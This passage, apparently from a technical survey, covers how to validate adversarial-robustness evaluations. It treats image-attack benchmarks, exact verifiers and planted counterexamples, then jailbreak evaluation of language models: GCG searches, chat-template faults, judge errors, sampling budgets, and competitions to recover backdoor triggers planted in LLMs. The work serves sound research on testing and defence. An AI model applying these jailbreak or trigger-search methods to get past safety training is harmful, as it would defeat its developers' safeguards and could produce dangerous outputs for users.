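The 72% figure for CIFAR-10 came from a larger model that was trained for longer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan have not released that model or its training code, so Zhang and colleagues used the public code to train their own, which had 62% accuracy under AutoAttack. The larger model might be somewhat more robust than the one they broke.

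This episode is good evidence, with some reservations, that the test is useful on a new and unusual defense. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr helped write both the test paper and the re-evaluation, so the trial was not fully independent. Zhang and colleagues give no R-ASR, so a reader can't tell how hard their version of the test was. They also report no test score for their own attacks. A score near 1 would have suggested that 11% and 14% are close to the true values, and a low score that accuracy could fall further.

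### Gradients that look meaningful

Part of the enthusiasm for this defense came from the images that attacks on it produce. If an attacker starts with a blank image and changes it without limit until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat, the result usually looks like noise. With Fort and Lakshminarayanan's model, the result has recognizable cat-like features. They proposed the "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", which holds that a model is robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

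It was reasonable to take the pictures seriously, because earlier research had found that many robust models have interpretable gradients. Also, if an unbounded attack can produce an image of a cat, the model's gradients must be useful at least for large changes, so the model passes one of the standard checks for gradient masking.

The conclusion doesn't follow from either argument. Even if robust models have interpretable gradients, a model with interpretable gradients may not be robust. An attack that makes good progress over large distances can still get stuck among the small spikes near a clean image, and robust accuracy at 8/255 depends only on the model's behavior there. Zhang and colleagues found that this model had highly interpretable gradients but little robustness. The same was true of ME-Net, an earlier defense that reconstructs images using matrix estimation. Tramèr and colleagues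 had already shown that its robustness was low.

Fort (2025) disputes part of this interpretation. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defense, which combines all 54 layers of the network. That is higher than 14%, but it comes from a different model and attack, and it is less than half of the original 48%.

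Fort also objects that some successful attacks change what people see. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes to choose from. Like the model, the audience mostly saw a road in a picture that had been a house, and a mountain in one that had been the sea. If a change of 8/255 turns a picture of a house into one of a road, the model is right to change its answer, and counting the image as a failure understates the model's robustness.

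Two images are too few to show that this matters much. The audience also had to choose from a few suggested classes, which makes it easier to agree with the model. For this to explain the fall from 48% to 14%, the attack would have to change the apparent class of about a third of all test images. Zhang and colleagues found that some changes in examples from their own attack were interpretable, such as a cat that became more like a dog, while others were not. A proper test would have people label a random sample of attacked images without suggested classes, then compare their answers with those for the clean versions.

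### How widely researchers use the test

Few defense papers appear to run the binarization test. The clearest published use since 2022 is the re-evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere", which was done by critics of the defense rather than its developers. The official code, Google Research's *active-adversarial-tests* (2022), had 18 stars and three forks on GitHub in April 2025. These numbers are weak evidence, because researchers can download code without starring or forking it, but a standard tool would normally have far more of both.

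Developers who check for gradient masking still mostly use passive checks. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) is a fairly thorough example. It reports results for Square and AutoAttack and plots a smooth loss surface. It also shows that multi-step attacks beat single-step ones and that a larger perturbation bound reduces accuracy almost to zero. The paper finds masking in two rival defenses, CAAA and SODEF, because black-box attacks did better on them than AutoAttack's white-box attacks.

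*Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) adds a function to a network that sets some internal values to zero, and acknowledges that this could obstruct gradient attacks. The paper looks for masking in three ways:

- It uses AutoAttack to check that the black-box attack finds no adversarial examples that the white-box attacks missed.
- It checks that the modified network withstands adversarial examples made on the original one.
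- It measures certified robustness with randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.

These checks are sensible, and evaluators exposed the neural ODE defense on RobustBench with an attack transferred from the original network. But Square can miss mild masking, as it did with MeanSparse, and a certificate from randomized smoothing applies to the voting version of the model, not to the network itself. The binarization test would have addressed the concern in the paper more directly by showing whether the attack could get past the added function.

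Convenience probably explains much of the difference. A developer can run AutoAttack with a few lines of code and compare the result with a public leaderboard. The binarization test requires separating the readout from the rest of the model, adapting the attack to two classes and adjusting the difficulty. After this extra work, the resulting score can only weaken the paper's main claim or leave it unchanged.

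## Testing attack code against known answers

The binarization test creates a known answer by altering the model. An evaluator can also keep the model unchanged and compare an attack's result with a reference, the smallest change that fools the model on each image. If that change is 4/255 for an image and the smallest the attack finds is 6/255, an evaluator relying on the attack would wrongly count the image as robust at a bound of 5/255. The reference is hard to obtain. AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, uses the best result found by any of a large group of attacks. Exact verification computes the true minimum, but only for small networks.

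### Equal budgets and a shared reference

AttackBench gives every attack 2,000 queries per image. Each run of the model and each gradient computation counts as one query. PGD needs one of each per step, so it gets 1,000 steps. Without a shared limit, an attack that restarts many times can look better than others only because it uses more computing time.

AttackBench enforces this limit with a wrapper around each model. Once the budget runs out, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but makes no more progress (Cinà et al., appendix).

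Some attacks search directly for the smallest change, but PGD and APGD need a fixed bound. For these, AttackBench starts at 1/255 and doubles the bound until the attack succeeds, then narrows the range by repeatedly trying the midpoint. The search takes ten runs, which share the 2,000 queries, so each gets about 100 steps.

The score comes from a curve of robust accuracy against the bound. A stronger attack has a lower curve. U(a) is the area under the curve of attack a, from 0 to ε₀, the bound at which the reference reduces accuracy to zero. U* is the same area for the reference, and ρ₀ is clean accuracy. The score on one model, called local optimality, is

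LO(a) = (ρ₀ε₀ − U(a)) / (ρ₀ε₀ − U*)

An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ has an area of ρ₀ε₀ and scores 0. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1. (The published formula has ρ(ε₀) where ρ₀ should be. Under the reference, accuracy at ε₀ is zero by definition, and the surrounding text describes clean accuracy.)

Suppose a model classifies three images correctly, and two attacks find these smallest changes, in units of 1/255:

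| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Attack B | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Reference | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The reference takes the smaller number in each column, so ε₀ is 6. Each area is the average of its row, with values above 6 counted as 6. That gives 4.67 for A, 4.33 for B and 4 for the reference. Clean accuracy is 100%, so A scores (6 − 4.67) / (6 − 4) = 67% and B scores 83%. AttackBench averages such scores over several models to get an attack's global optimality, and ranks attacks by it.

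The hardest image strongly affects the score because it sets ε₀. If the example had a fourth image on which both attacks needed 60/255, A would score 97% and B 99%, although neither would have improved on the first three. Scores are therefore comparable only on the same models and images, and a high score doesn't guarantee an accurate result at 8/255.

### Differences between implementations

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the attacks' original code, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. The paper reports 815 experiments, but its breakdown adds up to 650. No attack reached 100%, which is a reason to combine several. For the L∞ norm on CIFAR-10, the targeted and untargeted versions of APGD did best, at 97.6% and 97.5%.

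Versions of the same attack sometimes differed greatly. In this table, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, and EAD is an older attack designed for that norm.

| Attack | Norm and dataset | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | L1, CIFAR-10 | Original, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% |
| APGD | L∞, CIFAR-10 | Original, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| APGD | L∞, ImageNet | AdvLib, 97.0% | Original, 39.1% |
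| EAD | L1, CIFAR-10 | Foolbox, 70.0% | ART, 53.3% |

The gap between the original APGD and ART's version comes largely from a default setting. ART starts the attack from five random points, while the original starts from one, so ART's version runs out of queries before the search reaches small bounds. The extra starts might help an evaluator with no query limit. The original code is also not always the safest choice. It did badly on ImageNet, probably because it used the cross-entropy loss where AdvLib used DLR.

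The paper announces five programming errors but describes only three, all of which cause crashes:

- The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from an image that already fools the model, crashes if any image in the batch lacks such a starting point.
- Torchattacks' version of DeepFool crashes if a label equals the number of classes.
- Foolbox's version of FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest change, crashes in the projection step when it tries to change as few pixels as possible.

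The other two may be inefficiencies in FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change using a loss on the logits. Some versions compute the gradients of two logits separately instead of the gradient of their difference. Each step then takes three queries instead of two, so the same query budget allows about 667 steps instead of 1,000.

Silent faults do more harm than crashes, which the evaluator notices. AttackBench masks one such fault because its wrapper saves the best example even when the library would return a worse one, as the PGD code in four popular libraries did. A high score therefore shows that the search works, but the library may still return the wrong image. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises users to audit an implementation before relying on it.

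### When every attack misses

AttackBench's reference is only the best known answer. If every attack misses the same adversarial example, the reference is too large and all the scores can be wrong. Suppose image 3 in the example above has an adversarial example at 1/255 that neither attack found. The true minimums are then 2, 4 and 1, and ε₀ falls to 4. Attack A now scores 40% and attack B 20%, so the earlier ranking was also wrong.

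This probably affects at least one of the real models. AttackBench includes k-Winners-Take-All, on which Square broke many images that gradient attacks had missed. But all 20 tested attacks use gradients, and Cinà and colleagues leave gradient-free attacks to future work.

### Exact answers for small networks

A verifier, such as the solver of Tjeng and colleagues, settles whether an adversarial example exists within a bound. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a verifier called Reluplex to compute the smallest change by binary search:

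1. Run an ordinary attack. If it finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.042, the true minimum is at most 0.042.
2. Ask the verifier whether one exists within half that distance, 0.021.
3. If it finds one, lower the upper limit to that example's distance. If it proves that none exists, raise the lower limit to 0.021.
4. Repeat at the midpoint until the two limits are less than 0.001 apart. Starting from 0.042, this takes at most six calls.

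One study tested the Carlini–Wagner attack on a small network that classifies handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. The network has about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units. For each of ten images, the study tried to make the network predict each of the nine wrong digits, which gave 90 cases. It then repeated the experiment on an adversarially trained version of the network.

For the L∞ norm, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one. On both networks, the true minimum distance in the finished cases averaged about 12% less than the distance the attack found. At a bound of 0.1, an attack with that error would miss images whose true minimum distance is between about 0.088 and 0.1. In many cases the true distance was 30% or 40% smaller, because the attack had got stuck in a local minimum. Restarting the attack after random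 steps did not help much.

On the ordinary network, the attack's distances averaged 0.042 in the cases that finished and about 0.078 in those that timed out. The finished cases were therefore not typical, and the attack's error could be quite different in those that timed out.

Exact answers can also settle whether a defense works. In the 35 cases that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165. The minimum fell in seven of those cases, but no future attack can overturn the average increase across the 35.

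Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, made a much larger comparison. They ran seven simple or well-known attacks on about 2,250 images from each of two datasets, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and computed the true minimums with MIPVerify, the solver-based method of Tjeng and colleagues. The best result from the seven attacks was too large by 4.1% on average for digits and 2.2% for CIFAR-10. This small gap supports AttackBench's use of a pooled reference for ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but it offers little evidence about defenses that mask gradients, which the study did not include. Marro and Lombardi released the results as the UG100 dataset, so developers can test a new attack against exact answers without running a solver.

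Scale is the main limitation. The networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million. The CIFAR-10 networks classified at most 56% of clean images correctly. The project took about 45,000 processor-core hours, and the solver still failed to find a proven minimum for 12% of the digits and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images. Marro and Lombardi also proved that deciding whether a network of this type has an adversarial example within a given bound is NP-complete, so any exact method will probably be very slow on some networks.

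An evaluator with a large model can still apply the same defense to a small network and test the attack code on it. A large error would be a good reason to distrust the attack, but a small one would be weaker evidence that the attack works on the large model, since new problems can appear at full size.

### Hidden examples for testing verifiers

Verifiers have bugs too, and a false proof would make a correct attack look wrong. In 2023, at the annual verifier competition VNN-COMP, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case in one benchmark. The proofs were wrong because of a problem with an external solver, but no competitor had found a counterexample to expose them.

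To catch such errors, *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) planted adversarial examples in 26 small networks. A good attack should find the planted example in the binarization test, but attacks should miss these ones, because verifiers often run a quick attack first. If that attack succeeded, the run would end before the proof code started.

The inputs were 10, 25 or 75 random numbers with random labels. For each network, Zhou and colleagues chose ten inputs and a point near a corner of each one's ε-ball. They then trained the network toward two conflicting goals:

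- **A wrong answer at each chosen point.** The loss pushed the wrong class's logit until it led by 0.01. A larger lead would have made the point easier to find.
- **Correct answers elsewhere in the ball.** Adversarial training used the PGD results from up to 300 recent epochs, so that fixing one weak spot didn't reopen another. In tests on one type of network, no planted example stayed hidden when training used only the latest results.

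Zhou and colleagues then attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with PGD using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. They kept only the 206 of 260 inputs on which both attacks failed. On these inputs, the attacks would give a robust accuracy of 100% when the true value is 0%. Ordinary networks may rarely contain such well-hidden examples, but the result shows that a reference value based on the best attacks known can be very wrong.

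The benchmark exposed false proofs in three verifiers:

| Verifier | Networks with false proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Two with average pooling | Error in a shared library, now fixed |
| NeuralSAT | The same two | The same error |
| Marabou, 2023 version | One with tanh units and two vision transformers | Unknown |

Average pooling slides a window over an image and replaces each patch with its average. The auto_LiRPA library, which α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share, treated the window as always moving by exactly its own width, and gave wrong results without a warning when it didn't. VNN-COMP had relied on comparing verifiers with one another, but these two would have agreed on the false proofs. Marabou had a separate fault and gave false proofs for 29 of the 30 planted examples in the three affected networks. Its developers suspect that the fault lies in the connection to Gurobi,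 a commercial solver.

A verifier can pass this test and still have a milder bug. Zhou and colleagues made two verifiers search too small a ball and shrank their internal bounds by the same fraction. The first false proof appeared only when that fraction reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network and verifier. Every planted example lies in the outermost 2% of its ball, so much less shrinkage would have excluded it, but the verifiers probably ran out of time before completing a false proof.

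SoundnessBench also includes inputs with no planted example, so developers can't assume that every proof is wrong. The first version used in the competition lacked this protection. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that every case has a counterexample, so a verifier could pass by never claiming a proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) omits that statement and adds a second type of network.

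### Attacks that exceed the bound

An attack can also overcount its successes by including examples that violate the threat model, which makes the defense look weaker than it is. Most checks for weak attacks don't catch this error, because an attack that violates the threat model easily outperforms one-step attacks, black-box attacks and random sampling.

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' re-evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" had a bug that let the attack exceed its perturbation limit. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each of which limited the change to 8/255 but measured it from the previous round's output instead of from the clean image. A pixel that started at 100 could move to 108, then 116, then 124, when it should never have gone above 108.

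Fort, one of the defense's developers, measured total changes of 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 (out of 255) after the first four rounds. One image had changed by 83/255, about ten times the 8/255 bound, and 20 rounds could reach 160/255. A change of 128/255 can turn any image solid gray, so the near-zero accuracy in the first version did not show how robust the defense was at 8/255.

Fort found the bug in December 2024, after a separate implementation that tracked the size of the changes gave different results. Zhang and colleagues confirmed it and corrected the attack. The bug invalidated the original figure but not their main conclusion.

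Checking an adversarial example is much easier than finding one. It takes a subtraction and a run of the model. The separate script that Zhang and colleagues now run on their saved images does both. A minimal version for a defense without randomness could look like this:

```python
bound = 8 / 255
broken = 0
for clean, saved, label in zip(clean_images, saved_images, labels):
    within_bound = abs(saved - clean).max() <= bound + 1e-6
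    valid_pixels = saved.min() >= 0 and saved.max() <= 1
    if within_bound and valid_pixels and defense(saved) != label:
        broken += 1
print("robust accuracy is at most", 1 - broken / len(labels))
```

The script should load the clean images from the original dataset, not from the attack program. The faulty attack enforced a limit in every round but measured it from the wrong starting image, so a check that reused that image would have passed. The evaluator should also save the exact pixel values, because ordinary image files round them, which can undo a successful attack.

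Suppose an attack appears to break 97 of 100 images, but the script finds that 80 of those changes exceed the bound. Only 17 successes count, so the results show that robust accuracy is at most 83%, not 3%. Those 80 images may still have adversarial examples within the bound, so the evaluator should attack them again with corrected code.

Publishing the saved images also lets others check the result without the attack's code. Fort traced the bug through the team's private code repository, but anyone with the attacked images could have seen that the changes were too large.

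## Checking jailbreak evaluations of language models

A jailbreak is a text that gets a language model to break its developer's rules. It is harder to check than an adversarial image, because checking it requires deciding whether the model's response is harmful. Researchers usually use another language model, called a judge, to label responses as harmful or harmless. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that get a response the judge labels as harmful.

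*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several other differences. Jailbreaks have no ε-ball, the limit on pixel changes that ensures a picture of a cat still shows a cat. Instructions for building a bomb are harmful whatever text produced them, so researchers put almost no limits on the attacker's text. The input is also discrete. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so an attack can't move the input a short distance along a gradient.

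The best-known gradient attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens to the request. It uses gradients only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model to test them. At default settings this takes 256,000 runs per request, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). Rando and colleagues call such searches close to random, and wrote in 2025 that human experts still found stronger attacks than programs did.

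Because of these changes, some checks on image attacks don't work for jailbreaks. There is no perturbation bound for an evaluator to enlarge or remove. A black-box attack that beats a gradient attack still proves that the gradient attack missed something, but this is so common with language models that it is little help in judging any one evaluation. Convergence checks, comparisons with random sampling and planted answers all still work.

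An attack's results also no longer give an upper bound on robustness, because the judge may flag harmless responses as harmful. A jailbreak evaluation can therefore overestimate or underestimate robustness.

| Fault | Measured success rate | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Search stopped early | Too low | Plot success against steps |
| Wrong chat template | Usually too low | Compare the attack's target with the model's own output, token by token |
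| Tokens that no text produces | Too high | Re-encode the whole conversation |
| Unequal budgets | Favors the attack with more attempts | Compare attacks at equal budgets |
| One response per request | Too low | Sample many responses |
| Judge errors | Too low or too high | Have people label responses for each model and attack |

### Searches that stop early or have the wrong target

*AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolbox of twelve attacks that tests the attack text after every step instead of only at the end. The evaluator can then plot the success rate against the number of steps. If the curve is still rising at the last step, the search stopped too soon, which is the same problem the convergence indicator detects in image attacks. But the curve counts a request as broken after a single flagged response, so it can never fall, and a judge that wrongly flags responses will keep raising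 it.

An attack's loss can level off even when the search was flawed. GCG and many similar attacks try to make the model begin its response with a fixed, agreeable opening. A model can produce the opening and then refuse, or comply without using it. Beyer and colleagues measured how unnatural the usual opening is for various models by computing its loss on a harmless request for a blog post. Several models with extra safety training had extremely high losses even on this request, probably because their training data included similar openings.

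A quick check is to measure the loss on a harmless request. If it is high, the attack has to overcome the model's habits of phrasing as well as its safety training, and the model will look more robust than it is. R2D2, a model that its developers trained against GCG, fits this pattern. It did fairly well against other attacks that aim for the same opening, but remained vulnerable to PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request.

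### Templates and tokens

A chat template is the text that a program puts around each message to mark who is speaking. Models are sensitive to its details. Llama 2, for instance, starts every response with a whitespace token, which the evaluator must add to the attack's target by hand. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-2-7B with 100 requests. After 250 steps, the attack succeeded on 91 requests with the token and 63 without it. Leaving out the token therefore made the model look more robust than it was.

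This mistake is easy to miss because the program doesn't crash and the token is invisible in printed text. Comparing the target with one of the model's own responses, token by token, would reveal it. (*AdversariaLLM* also reports a gain of up to 28 points from such corrections. It used the same attack and almost the same model, so this is probably the same effect and not a second one.)

On Llama-3.1-8B, six plausible setups gave success rates from 47% to 85%. The lowest came from leaving out the system message, the general instructions that precede a conversation. The other five setups, which differed in their templates, token filters and numerical precision, gave rates from 71% to 85%. With 100 requests, each rate has a standard error of about four points, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

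Running many requests together in a batch can also change the responses, even when the model always picks its most likely token. With the standard code, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same response in a batch as it did alone only 19% of the time. *AdversariaLLM* includes replacement code that raises that rate to 71%. Evaluators can rerun a few requests one at a time to see whether batching affects their results.

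Re-encoding matters because attacks optimize tokens but users submit text. Suppose a request ends in "sun" and the attack's first token is "flower". During the attack these are two tokens, but a user can only type "sunflower", which the model's tokenizer may encode as one. The model then receives a different input, and the attack may stop working. *AdversariaLLM* re-encodes the whole conversation, while older tools re-encode only the added string and so miss merges where it meets the rest of the text.

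In 3,000 GCG runs, the full check caught 2% more unreachable sequences than older filters and affected 94% of runs. The second figure is much higher because each run had 250 candidates, so a rate of 2% would put about five unreachable ones in a typical run. The effect on the final result may be small. In Beyer and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeded on 77% of requests with a strict filter and 78% with an ordinary one. The check is still worth running on every final attack, because a success that no user could reproduce is as invalid as an image outside the ε-ball.

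### Unequal attempts and single responses

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. If each response has a probability p of being harmful, at least one of K independent responses is harmful with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. If p is 1%, this probability is 1% for one response and 98% for 392.

A method called generation exploitation, which changes only the settings for sampling responses, had a reported success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for GCG. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that generation exploitation got 392 responses per request and GCG got one. They repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models. On the one they plotted, single responses succeeded about 20% of the time under almost all settings, but the success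 rate over 49 responses rose with the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. The advantage came from combining varied responses with many attempts.

They also tested a simple baseline that sent each request unchanged 50 times at a high temperature. It succeeded on 83% of 160 requests to Llama-2-7B. An earlier study had tested 17 jailbreaks on these requests, with about 50 attempts each. The best reached 88%, and many stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. Some of the requests were also harmless. In the political activities category, only one of ten clearly violated the policy it was meant to violate. A model that properly answers harmless requests still counts as jailbroken, which inflates the success rates for both the jailbreaks and the baseline.

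Requests sent unchanged, without a jailbreak, serve as a baseline, as random sampling does for image attacks. A jailbreak adds nothing if it can't beat this baseline with the same number of attempts, and an evaluator who reports a low success rate without trying unchanged requests may have missed failures that are easy to trigger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama-2-7B 50 unchanged requests. When they sampled one response per request, all three judging methods gave a success rate of 0%. When they sampled 100 responses per request at an ordinary temperature, the three methods gave rates of 100%, 80% and 50%, and an informal manual review gave about 42%.

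The number of responses each attack may produce can also change which attack looks better. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack based on fictional scenarios with one that repeatedly rewrites the request. The rewriting attack led 64% to 32% when it was allowed up to 25 responses and the fictional attack only one. When each was allowed up to five, the fictional attack led 66% to 16%. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

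Attacks that sample the same number of responses can use different amounts of computation, because for some most of it goes to the search and for others to sampling. *AdversariaLLM* records the number of queries, the elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations, with separate totals for search and sampling.

### Errors by the judge

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, and any response that contains none of them counts as a success. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that translates requests into less common languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases under this rule. The success rate was 2.7% when a language model instead scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

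The scoring rules for that second judge came from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), in which Souly, Lu and Bowen found that older evaluation methods greatly overstate jailbreak success compared with human judgment. One reason is that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable, so it complies but gives a useless answer.

Stricter judges make mistakes too. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 responses that a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, but the percentages for harmful and harmless responses appear to be swapped.) The raters counted even partial compliance as harmful, whether or not the instructions would work, so a strict definition of harm does not explain the low figure.

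Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these responses. Their accuracy on responses in general may be higher, because the sample left out the many easy-to-judge plain refusals that StrongREJECT had correctly passed. The sample also can't be used to estimate how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed.

When a judge wrongly flags harmless responses as harmful, it inflates the success rates especially of attacks that make many attempts. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, an attack that gets 100 independent harmless responses to a request has a 63% chance of being counted as successful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged responses that people rated harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate, which samples up to 10,000 responses per request, had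 the lowest rate after the correction.

The correction can be too large when an attack produces several flagged responses to the same request. If 22% of flagged responses are truly harmful and the errors are independent, a set of five will include at least one harmful response 71% of the time. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request.

Judges can also miss successful jailbreaks. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that apologetic wording alone could shift judges' preferences about which response was safer by up to 98%. A model that apologizes and then complies might therefore pass as safe. *ADVERSA* (2026) hypothesizes that a judge's own safety training may make it score too conservatively and undercount jailbreaks, but does not measure this effect.

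The two kinds of error combine in a simple formula. Let α be the true success rate for single responses, T the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and F the share of harmless ones it flags. The expected measured rate is

measured rate = T·α + F·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable models and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The values of T and F below follow from their figures.

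| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful responses flagged (T) | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless responses flagged (F) | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model A looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Something similar seems to have happened in a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Beyer and colleagues estimated from a chart that an automated judge had rated o1 safe on 87.5% of requests and Claude on 78.9%, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers rated o1 safe on 92% and Claude on 90%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.38).

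Using several judges does not reliably prevent errors. On some kinds of request, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that at least one judge is wrong. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on 5.3 million responses and found that the gap between the attack success rates under the two judges varied by up to 25 percentage points across attacks and up to 24 across models.

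The most reliable check is to have people label a sample of responses for each model and attack. Beyer and colleagues suggest about 100. The sample should include responses that the judge didn't flag, or the evaluator can't find its misses. With estimates of T and F, the evaluator can solve the formula for the true rate, α = (measured rate − F) / (T − F). For model B, this gives (60% − 30%) / 60%, or 50%.

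Known answers can test judges as well as attacks. JudgeStressTest, released with *A Coin Flip for Safety*, contains 971 human-labeled responses that most judges misclassified. JudgeZoo, a companion to *AdversariaLLM*, runs 13 published judges and warns users when their settings differ from the originals, but a correctly configured judge can still be wrong.

### Planted triggers

Competitions on trojans come closest to testing a jailbreak search against known answers. A trojan is a hidden rule trained into a model that makes it produce a certain output when the input contains a certain trigger. In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, each model contained 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target outputs. Teams received all 100 targets, along with the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

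*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports two scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1, for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Recall measures how closely the submitted triggers resemble the planted ones. The forcing score measures how closely the model's output matches the target when it receives a submitted trigger.

| Method | Recall | Forcing score |
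|---|---|---|
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences | 0.14 to 0.17 | Not reported |

The winning team almost always found a string that worked, but its strings resembled the planted ones no more than random sentences did. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the nonzero recall of random sentences to accidental overlaps in short phrases. The models evidently had many working triggers that nobody had planted. A test of an attack should count finding any of these as a success, just as the binarization test accepts any adversarial example.

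The two GCG rows are the most useful result for evaluators. The same basic attack scored 0.068 with the public code and 0.987 in another version, on a task where every target had at least ten solutions. An evaluator who had run only the public code might have concluded that these outputs were very hard to trigger.

One team found that starting from a known trigger for one target made it much faster to find a trigger for another, apparently because of how the organizers had planted the triggers. An ordinary jailbreak search wouldn't have this shortcut. Most teams did nearly as well as the winner on the forcing score, and even simple evolutionary searches worked, so the task may have been fairly easy for a well-tuned search.

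*Finding Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Aligned LLMs* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) reports a competition that came closer to real jailbreaks. Each of five Llama-2-7B models had one planted trigger, which made the model comply with any harmful request it was added to. A separate model scored the responses, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. Across the 12 entries, teams recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. On one model, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but whose responses scored −7.1, compared with −5.2 for the trigger.

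Many searches failed even though a solution certainly existed. On the fifth model, the planted trigger scored −7.5 and the two leading teams reached −7.3 and −6.7. The other ten entries scored between −1.2 and 2.5, and five random strings had averaged 0.9 in the organizers' earlier test. Both leading teams narrowed their search by comparing the five models to find which tokens had changed most during training. Evaluators rarely have related models to compare, so their searches are more likely to perform like those of the other ten teams. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the same search has succeeded on comparable problems with known answers.

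### What a binarization test would require

Neither *AdversariaLLM* nor the recommendations of Beyer and colleagues include a counterpart of the binarization test, and the trojan competitions are the closest known substitute. A developer could combine ideas from the binarization test and the competitions. The planted output could be a harmless fixed sentence, as in the 2023 competition, so that a program could check for an exact match without a judge. The developer should confirm that the trigger works when submitted as text through the normal chat template. An attack with a template or encoding fault would then probably fail the test.

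Keeping the defense intact would be harder for a language model than for a classifier. The binarization test replaces only a classifier's last layer. A language model uses its last layer to choose every token, so the developer would probably have to fine-tune a copy of the whole model, which could weaken the safety training under test. The copy should at least refuse the same requests as the original.

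The developer would also need to adjust the task's difficulty. Training the copy to ignore strings that resemble the trigger would reduce the number of accidental solutions, much as extra inner points do in the binarization test. The strength of the training also affects difficulty. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) reports that the PICCOLO detector caught 81% of the trojans in a standard benchmark but almost none in some moderately trained models. As with images, the developer should run the same number of random strings to see how easy the task is.

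Planting many triggers in one model would save computation but can make them easier to find, as the 2023 shortcut shows. Separate models would avoid this but would require one fine-tuning run per trigger.

Such a test would suit attacks like GCG, which search through strings of tokens. An attack that rewrites requests persuasively would almost never find an arbitrary string, even if it were excellent at jailbreaking models. Testing it would require planting a weakness to a whole style of request, and then there would be no single correct answer. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a hidden behavior triggered by two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The detection method correctly identified role-play as an archaic character, but none of the prompts it found triggered the behavior. A test that checked only the model's output would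 have scored this as a complete failure.
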